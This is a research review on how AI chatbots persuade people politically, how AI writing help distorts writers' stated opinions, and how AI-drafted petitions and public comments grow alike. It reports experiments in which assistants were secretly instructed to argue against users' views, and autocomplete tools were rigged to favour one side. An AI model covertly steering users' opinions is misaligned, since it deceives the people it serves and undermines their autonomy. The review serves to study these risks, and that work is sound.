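*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions, because someone can agree with a cause and still do nothing about it. Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight existing petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant in the treatment group to sign, while the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website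 and enter a name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions, though by only about eight pence per person in the first experiment.

The chatbot's effect on support for the petition was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing. If people signed because the chatbot had convinced them of the cause, the versions that changed the most minds should also have collected the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three types of conversation), the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was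 0.18.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because they rest on so few data points. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. All eight strategies in the second experiment also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation to explain. More telling evidence is that the instruction to use facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures.

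Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who had. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result fits a familiar distinction in campaigning between winning people over and getting supporters to act.

This is partly reassuring for an official who receives the petition, since most of the extra signers would already have held the view. But it also makes petitions harder to compare. If one campaign uses a chatbot to mobilise its supporters and another doesn't, the first may collect many more signatures even if its cause is no more popular.

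### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the conversation was openly about the issue. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, described a subtler possibility to Science News, in which someone asks a chatbot about dinner and it mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A company could instruct the assistants of millions of users at once to make remarks like this.

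Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this. They built their own assistant, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, a hidden addition to the system prompt told the assistant to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
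- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without this instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. At the start, they told all participants that they might come across persuasive information, but not what it would be about.

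Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also converted one question into a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, and found that the hidden arguments shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, and the shift of 0.034 standard deviations was only just statistically significant.

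The same two models had larger effects in a separate survey experiment, where one conversation moved opinion on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.56 with the other model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had earlier compared models from four companies on immigration and the minimum wage. Velez and colleagues cite it as finding the Claude Sonnet family more persuasive than its rivals.

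### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The assistant had no opening to bring up basic income in most conversations. Participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, and basic income came up in around 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, only a third of these participants had encountered it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested money-related topics for conversation, which raised that share to 60%.

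The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning it averages over everyone who was supposed to receive the arguments, including the 40% who never did. If those people were unaffected, the whole effect came from the other 60%, and the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure. They count people as exposed only if the assistant argued its assigned side, and they adjust for cases where this happened without the hidden instruction. The instruction raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives about 0.067, and their own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.068.

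Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Correcting for it doubles the effect of hidden persuasion, but the open conversation still had about five times as much effect. One likely reason is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation and 212 in an open one. Repetition did not obviously help either. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

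The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation. Participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas some of the hidden remarks were weeks old by then. Among people who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14, but the researchers warn against treating this as causal because people were not randomly assigned to that group. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it after seeing how small the main effect was, so it is unknown how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. If it had faded as GPT-4o's effect did in the Science study, about 0.14 would have remained after a month.

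Participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this would deter a company from giving its assistant such an instruction. The deterrent looks fairly weak, though, because these participants trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks.

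If a company were caught biasing its chatbot, the chatbot could become less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. It was less persuasive when people had first been told that it was biased against their party.

### From one conversation to an electorate

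The estimated effect on a whole electorate is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by the average effect on them. The table uses the 21 points from the basic-income vote and assumes that every conversation moves voters in the same direction. The last column assumes that 40% of the effect remains after a month, roughly as in the Science study.

| Share of voters who have one persuasive conversation | Shift across all voters, straight away | Shift across all voters, after a month |
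|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 8% | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 10.5 points | 4.2 points |

The middle row uses Pew's late-October figure for US voters who had asked a chatbot for election information. The row almost certainly overstates what happened in the midterms. Many of those people only wanted facts, and their assistants had probably not been told to persuade them. It is also harder to change people's minds about a candidate in a well-known race than about an unfamiliar policy. Finally, the 21 points come from arguing against each person's existing view, whichever it was, while a campaign for one side gains few votes from people who already agree with it. If rival campaigns both use chatbots, their effects will at least partly cancel out.

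The calculation for hidden persuasion is different, because the 1-point effect already includes people who never received the arguments. If half of all voters used an assistant with such an instruction, the overall shift would be about half a point. The true figure could be zero or well over a point. The participants were also paid to use their assistant often. Velez and colleagues accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

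### When the voter brings up politics

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because people rarely have political conversations with chatbots. The best evidence for this comes from conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 of them from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, puts politics as a whole at only about half a percent, presumably because it defines politics more narrowly. It also found that just 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, also doubts that AI will significantly shape election results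 soon, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, only 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants, or almost one for every two people. Some participants probably had several, and many had none.

Figures from an ordinary week in September also understate how often people discuss elections with chatbots on the days they vote. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The latter share was roughly ten times as high as in September. Any effect of a conversation that day also has little time to fade before the person votes.

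Most of these people wanted information, but Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Many voters know little about such contests and have no party label to go by. An assistant could well have more influence there than in a presidential race, though none of these experiments tested a judicial election.

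In the field experiment, the assistant slipped a remark about basic income into a conversation about something else, so the experiment did not test what happens when a voter asks for advice. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who asked Claude for tactical advice, chose the subject herself and wanted an answer, so the assistant did not have to wait for an opening or hide what it was doing. A voter with no preference between two judges can also take the name an assistant offers without changing an existing opinion. A survey experiment that measures people's opinions and then argues against them provides little evidence about such voters.

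A smaller test by Velez and colleagues, run before their main experiment, comes somewhat closer. They paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income and five times the effect of the hidden remarks. So a slanted assistant can noticeably influence people once they are discussing the subject, even if it isn't openly campaigning. However, the test measured opinions about social media rather than votes, and participants were paid to raise the topic.

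The reassuring result therefore applies mainly to assistants that bring up politics unasked. For voters who ask about politics, the survey experiments may be a better guide to how much an assistant could influence them if it tried, though how much it influences them when nobody has told it to try is a separate question.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

An assistant can favour one side through what it includes or emphasises, without anyone intending it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people read the kind of summary popular chatbots give when asked simple questions about historical events. The summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. Dolan (2026) notes that this happened even when the information was accurate and the question neutral. Fact-checking the answers would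 therefore not have revealed the problem.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether framing alone can change a decision. They asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending, with help from either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue around particular values. People who used the value-framed chatbots made significantly different budget choices, which shows that framing alone can have an effect. Because the researchers added the framing deliberately, the experiment does not measure how much framing ordinary assistants use.

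A model's unintended slant could matter even if its effect on each person is small, because it may push most of the model's users the same way, while rival campaigns push voters in different directions. Models in the Danish test leaned towards three parties, but the voters were fictitious, so it is unknown whether real voters would have followed the advice.

Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, told Science News that users in her research who knew more about how AI models work were harder to persuade. She suspects that people see machines as less fallible than humans, and that knowing how often chatbots make mistakes could offer some protection.

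## Does AI-assisted writing still say what the writer thinks?

Someone who asks an assistant to draft a letter or a comment can read and correct the draft before sending it. Several recent experiments suggest that this check does less than people expect to keep the text close to the writer's own opinion.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, ran the largest of them. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave one of these to Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek, which wrote a new paragraph from it. They asked the writer to edit the new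 paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose whether they would rather use it or their own paragraph to explain their view to someone.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they were not choosing the AI version to save effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

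### What readers made of the paragraphs

A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, with about ten readers for each paragraph. They answered 29 questions about each text and its writer. The main results leave out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI version.

On 100-point scales, readers rated the writers about 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI version instead of the original. They also rated the text 23.4 points more informative, and its writer 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. The writers seemed better educated and richer too, and the odds that a reader took them for native English speakers were 4.1 times as high. For example, if readers of the original paragraphs took 80 in 100 writers for native speakers,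 readers of the AI versions would take about 94 in 100 for native speakers.

All these figures compare the AI version with the writer's own paragraph, which may itself be misleading. A clumsy paragraph can make people sound less sure than they are, and the AI version might then be more faithful, as many writers thought it was. Röttger and colleagues therefore compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves. On average, the impressions were less accurate when readers saw the AI version than when they saw the writer's own paragraph.

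In June 2026 the team tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. Readers could keep 20p or send some of it to a paragraph's author in the hope of a return, and they sent 1.6p more to writers who had used AI. In another experiment, the AI versions shifted readers' opinions 1.4 points more than the human versions did. Both differences were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. But AI changed weak writing more than strong writing, so the largest differences may partly reflect how poor the original paragraphs were.

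### How much of the text the writer supplies

Readers' impressions changed less when the model had more of the writer's own text to work from. The table gives the average change across the 20 questions that used a 100-point scale.

| What the model received | Average change in readers' impressions |
|---|---|
| Only the 0–100 rating | 10.5 points |
| Bullet-point reasons | 10.2 points |
| The full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 points |
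| The full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 points |

Adding reasons to the request made almost no difference. The distortion fell only when the model had the writer's sentences, probably because a bullet point contains little of the phrasing that makes someone sound hesitant or angry. The three models barely differed, with averages between 8.6 and 8.8 points.

An AI assistant can change a text's meaning even when asked only for light edits. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. In its "grammar" edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason and dropped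 the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's suggestions for improving each essay, which may explain some of the changes that went beyond grammar.

Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns. Students argued from personal experience more often than the models, which relied more on statistics and logic. Replacing personal experience with statistics makes a comment on a proposed rule less useful, since an agency can look up statistics itself.

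AI polishing can also easily remove anger. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four small open models to polish thousands of short messages. In one message, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". For every tenth of the text that a model changed, the messages lost nearly 10% of the hostility signal that software had detected in the originals, but less than 1% of the topic signal. An official reading polished letters might therefore learn what people object to without learning how angry they are. However, the models were much smaller than those behind the main assistants, and the one that changed only a tenth of the text preserved nearly all of the signal.

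Abdulhai and colleagues also found an effect that looks like the opposite of Röttger's. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a chatbot. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among those without one. The results probably differ because Röttger's models always had the writer's view to work from, whereas people can ask a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness without stating a view. Participants also chose how much to rely on the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write the essay.

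### Three attempted remedies

Röttger and colleagues asked their writers which changes they would accept. On a scale from 0 to 100, acceptance averaged 81 for seeming clearer and 35 for seeming more politically extreme. The researchers then tried to reduce the changes that writers disliked.

In a new study of 669 writers, some saw a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One of the messages warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings measurably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text, and that writers may be accepting some distortion in return for clarity. But writers can't learn from a general warning whether the paragraph in front of them overstates their view. A shift of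 four or five points in 100 is hard to notice in a single text, so writers could know about the tendency and still miss it in their own case.

Next, the team added a 113-word instruction to the prompt. It described the problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's stance. The models in this study, which worked from bullet points, made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

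Choosing among several drafts worked better. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two reward models, which predict how people will rate a text. One used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it). The other predicted where readers would place each of ten AI drafts. The system then used these predictions to choose the draft with the smallest penalty. Each point by which a draft was further from the midpoint of 50 than the writer's paragraph added 0.69 to the penalty, and each point by which it was closer added 0.45. The penalty was higher for extreme drafts because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme.

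Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70, 20 points from the middle. A draft that scores 78 is 8 points too extreme, so its penalty is 8 × 0.69, or 5.5. A draft that scores 60 is 10 points too moderate, so its penalty is 10 × 0.45, or 4.5. The system picks the second draft even though it is further from the writer's position.

This method reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen drafts also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, because readers tend to see those qualities in people who express strong opinions. Röttger and colleagues point out that AI companies have little incentive to make an assistant less distorting if users then like it less. A public body that offered its own drafting tool for a consultation would not face the same commercial pressure.

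### When the draft changes the writer's mind

AI-assisted text can also match the writer's opinion because the tool has changed that opinion. In an early demonstration, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an autocomplete tool, built on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose tool favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without a tool. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

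Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues found similar effects with models newer than GPT-3. Dolan (2026) reports their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some of them received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, those participants ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote without help. That is about as far as one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on basic income in the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect.

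Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected, but the earlier experiment had found that people who disagree with suggestions accept fewer of them, so the selection should, if anything, have made a shift towards the tool's position harder to find.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after researchers had measured their opinions on the topic. Participants who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither approach helped.

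Warnings about bias did make ChatGPT less persuasive in the conversations that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied. The difference may be that people find it easier to discount what a distrusted chatbot tells them than an argument they have just written themselves. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments cannot identify the mechanism. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, so the shift may not last.

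For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's session with an opinionated autocomplete tool. Many had decided whether they agreed with a suggestion before working out what they thought. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong", and ended up covering fake news and harassment. In the logs of 1,291 sessions, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were roughly four times as high when the writer had seen a suggestion on it. In the parts that people wrote entirely themselves, the odds were still 65% higher.

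The writers felt in full control because they could reject anything they disliked. But they could only judge the ideas the tool offered, and those all leaned one way. An ordinary assistant is not instructed to favor one side, and it will normally write a comment opposing a rule if someone asks for one. The experiments therefore do not show that such an assistant would change the person's mind about the rule. It could still influence which reasons they give, and perhaps which ones they come to believe matter most.

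### Does approving a draft make it one's own?

People regularly put their names to words they did not write. Politicians deliver speeches by speechwriters, and most people who sign a petition did not help write it. The philosopher Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, argues that people become accountable for an academic paper by submitting it under their name, whoever wrote it. The same principle would suit public comments, since people who file a false claim should not be able to blame a chatbot for it.

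However, a text may be poor evidence of what its sender thinks even if the sender is accountable for it. An official may use a comment to judge what the writer knows, how strongly they feel and which objection matters most to them. The official can learn little of this from the writer's approval of the text, because people approve text so readily. Some of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggested sentences merely because the suggestions did not contradict what they had planned to say, and two began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on the chatbot felt that their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone.

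*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports from two small studies that people did not feel they owned text an AI had written for them, but did not publicly name the AI as its author either. Their sense of ownership grew when they had more influence over the text, but personalising the text for them made no difference.

Readers may not notice that anything is missing. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, people rated AI imitations of speakers on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as more authentic than the speakers' real contributions.

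Whether a writer's approval of AI-drafted text is enough depends on the text's purpose. Approval is enough for a petition, and it is reasonable evidence that someone supports or opposes a proposed rule. But if a comment is valuable because of the writer's own experience, the agency may learn more from a rough sentence the writer wrote than from a polished paragraph the writer approved.

### People who find writing hard

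Some people who use an assistant would otherwise send nothing, or send something an official would struggle to follow. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a research review, describes students with dyslexia, ADHD and autism who turn to ChatGPT when they have trouble organising their thoughts. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study of autistic workers in which an AI model was described as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication.

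The results from Röttger and colleagues suggest that people whose own writing represents them badly have the most to gain from AI assistance. It raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points among people whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident (the 10th percentile), compared with 2.6 points among those who already seemed confident (the 90th percentile). Officials may also take a second-language writer's argument more seriously once the grammar no longer distracts from it. Readers might wrongly assume that the person is a native speaker, but they could understand the person's view better. AI made readers' impressions less accurate on average, but it could still have made their impressions of these writers more accurate.

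This help has drawbacks beyond any single text. *NeuroBridge* (2025) objects that most communication tools for autistic people encourage them to adapt to dominant social norms. If AI changes the least polished writing most, it will also tend to make people's comments more alike.

A person who struggles with writing might sensibly accept sounding slightly too extreme to be understood. The evidence suggests they can reduce the distortion by giving the assistant a full draft, however rough, instead of a list of points. In the main study, providing a draft cut the average change in readers' impressions by about 40% when the model was told to "improve" it, and by about half when told to "rewrite" it. The researchers did not test dictated notes or drafts in another language, which some of these writers would find much easier to produce.

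## Do AI-written petitions and comments become more alike, and whose views go missing?

An AI draft that distorts a person's opinion misleads officials about that person. If thousands of people send similar drafts, officials may also lose the variety of facts and reasons they hoped to collect. This loss of variety is called homogenization, and it can happen even when each text improves. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar ones to different people.

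Suppose a thousand people comment on a proposed overtime rule. If their comments share only a style, with the same vocabulary and paragraph structure, the agency loses little. If they also make the same argument, such as that employers will cut hours, the agency learns one reason when it might have learned fifty. If an assistant has nudged all the commenters towards the same viewpoint, the agency is misled about what the public wants.

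### Measuring how alike texts are

Researchers usually begin by having a model turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

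Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of u. The homogeneity H of n texts is the average over all pairs:

H = [sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i < j] / [n(n − 1) / 2]

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers, one for libraries and one for playgrounds. Petition A is about a library and has the embedding (1, 0). Petition B is mainly about a playground but mentions the library, so it has (0.6, 0.8). Petition C is only about the playground and has (0, 1). All three embeddings have length 1, so the similarities are 0.6 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. Their average is 1.4 / 3, or 0.47. If a drafting tool adds a passage about playgrounds to petition A and changes its embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the three similarities become 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average rises to 0.79.

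Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. They reflect wording as well as meaning, so a higher similarity score doesn't show whether style, arguments or viewpoints have converged.

The similarity score also needs a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a paper that had treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign that language models were converging. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Texts written for the same purpose will always look somewhat alike, so the useful measure is how much more alike they become when people get an AI tool.

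### What happened on Change.org

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The tool ran on a 2023 model from OpenAI. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026), Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and used about 360,000 of them to estimate the tool's effects.

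Change.org tested the tool for six months and then released it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023. Australians had to wait until late December for logistical reasons, which gave the researchers eleven weeks in which to compare countries with and without it. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in countries with the tool) − (change in Australia)

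If similarity had risen by 0.07 in the three countries and by 0.01 in Australia, for example, the estimated effect would be 0.06. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the general spread of ChatGPT. This works only if the countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends, as they had for length, vocabulary, reading level, comments and signatures before the tests began.

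Access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long. The average similarity between petitions from the same country and week rose by 0.056, from 0.240. Both estimates include petitions from people who had access to the tool but didn't use it. By the last of the eleven weeks, the researchers' detector classified 68% of petitions as AI-written in the countries with the tool, compared with 28% in Australia, where people could still use other assistants. The effect on petitions drafted with the tool was therefore probably larger.

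Petitioners wrote about almost the same mix of topics as before, but their style clearly changed. The share of titles containing "implement" rose from under 1% to between 4% and 5%, and American spelling and vocabulary became more common in Britain, Canada and Australia. Titles also became slightly less concrete, which suggests that some local detail disappeared. Corpus and colleagues did not measure whether petitioners gave the same reasons more often, so the study is much better evidence of similar writing than of similar arguments.

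### Better writing but no more signatures

The tool did not help petitions attract support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 points. This second fall is statistically significant if the margin of error is calculated by grouping the data by month, but not by country, because there are only four countries. The results are stronger evidence that the tool had no large benefit than that it did harm.

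The petitions were better written after the tool was introduced, so poor writing does not explain the result. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions on five-point scales, and the average score rose from 2.73 to 3.43 for writing quality and from 2.46 to 3.12 for persuasiveness. Each extra point of persuasiveness multiplied a petition's odds of getting a comment by 2.4 before the tool, but by only about 1.2 afterwards. Polished writing may once have been a sign that a petitioner cared enough to put in the effort, but it no longer is if anyone can get it from a tool.

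Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who had written at least two petitions. Among those who gained access to the tool in between, second petitions were 39% longer than first ones, and the share that received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But second petitions also did worse among people who had the tool both times and people who never had it. In the researchers' statistical model, the extra fall for people who gained access was well within the margin of error. The results for repeat writers therefore confirm that the tool made petitions longer, but add little evidence that it made them less successful.

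The researchers suggest that the tool may improve a petition's prose without adding the local knowledge that makes a cause convincing. Readers may also distrust text that sounds like AI, although Change.org did not tell them which petitions the tool had helped to write. Or petitioners may feel less attached to a text they did not write and share it less, which would matter because most signatures come through friends, social media and news coverage. The study cannot separate these explanations. People may also be willing to sign only so many petitions, in which case improving all of them at once would not raise the average number of signatures. In the experiments where chatbots increased signing, they talked directly to potential signers, while the Change.org tool helped only the petitioner.

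The tool also does not seem to have brought in people who would otherwise have stayed silent. The number of people writing petitions remained within the range expected from earlier trends, and people whose first petition had failed did no better with the tool.

A current model might produce more varied petitions. When Change.org briefly switched to a different model in mid-2024, petitions became noticeably shorter, so at least some of the effects depend on the model. The company has since made its AI tool more prominent, and in early 2026 some visitors to its home page had to use AI to start a petition.

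### The same few arguments

*Argument Collapse* (2026) measures variety in arguments directly by comparing essays by people and by language models on the same New York Times debates. Of the main arguments that people made, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% for models given no instruction to vary their answers. Models from different companies kept making the same arguments, so using different assistants would not restore much variety.

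The models' supporting points were also more alike than people's. Among essays that shared a main argument, 9.1% of the models' supporting points were unique, compared with 41% of people's. The models more often repeated general, hedged points, while people more often gave concrete ones tied to the topic.

Newer models can still give very similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers, so most requests would probably produce more variety.

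AI editing can also make viewpoints more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI edits to the student essays on self-driving cars moved texts with differing positions towards support for the technology. An agency that received the edited essays as comments would overestimate public support.

### A test on real regulations

Spangher and colleagues used their collection of US rulemaking comments to build DOCKETBench, a test of whether models can reproduce the range of points the public makes about a proposal. The test covers 558 dockets with 43,371 distinct claims from real comments. For each docket, a model was given the proposed provisions and predicted the claims the public would make. A second model then compared the predicted claims with the real ones.

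The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which are now well behind the best models. They used three main measures:

- Precision is the share of the model's claims that at least one real commenter also made. If a model writes 40 claims and 8 of them match a real one, precision is 20%.
- Recall is the share of real claims that the model also made. If commenters made 50 claims and the model reproduced 15, recall is 30%.
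- The agreement score covers only pairs in which a model and a commenter address the same point. It is the number of pairs on the same side divided by the number on the same or opposing sides. With 12 pairs on the same side and 8 on opposing sides, it is 0.6.

Without extra help, the models had precision of 18% to 30% and recall of 27% to 40%. Most of the unmatched claims were on topics that commenters had raised, but made points that no commenter had made. Such a point could be sound, or even useful to an agency, but it isn't evidence of what the public thinks.

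The models' claims also differed in kind from those in real comments:

| Type of claim | GPT-5-mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports the proposal | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argues about procedure, such as unclear requirements | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Appeals to values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
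| Draws on personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5-mini wrote cautious, lawyerly comments that accepted the rule and asked for changes to its wording. It and the other models commented on 78% to 99% of a docket's provisions, while real commenters concentrated on 46%. An agency relying on such comments could not tell which parts of a rule worried people most. It might also miss good suggestions, including the kind of wording that agencies sometimes copy into final rules.

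### Are labour unions especially badly represented?

Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions, while the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed least with expert organisations. GPT-5-mini's agreement score was 0.48 with unions, 0.60 with industry and 0.65 with government bodies. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, and the models tended to oppose claims about safety more often than claims about procedure or costs. Spangher and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the gap between unions and other groups.

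The models' low agreement with unions is weak evidence of a bias peculiar to AI, because human commenters also disagree with unions unusually often. The researchers compared claims from real comments with claims in other dockets at the same agency. These commenters agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups between 23% and 36% of the time. By that standard, the models were no more opposed to unions than people were. But the comparison includes only 112 pairs involving unions and matches people commenting on different rules, so it doesn't settle whether the models are biased against unions.

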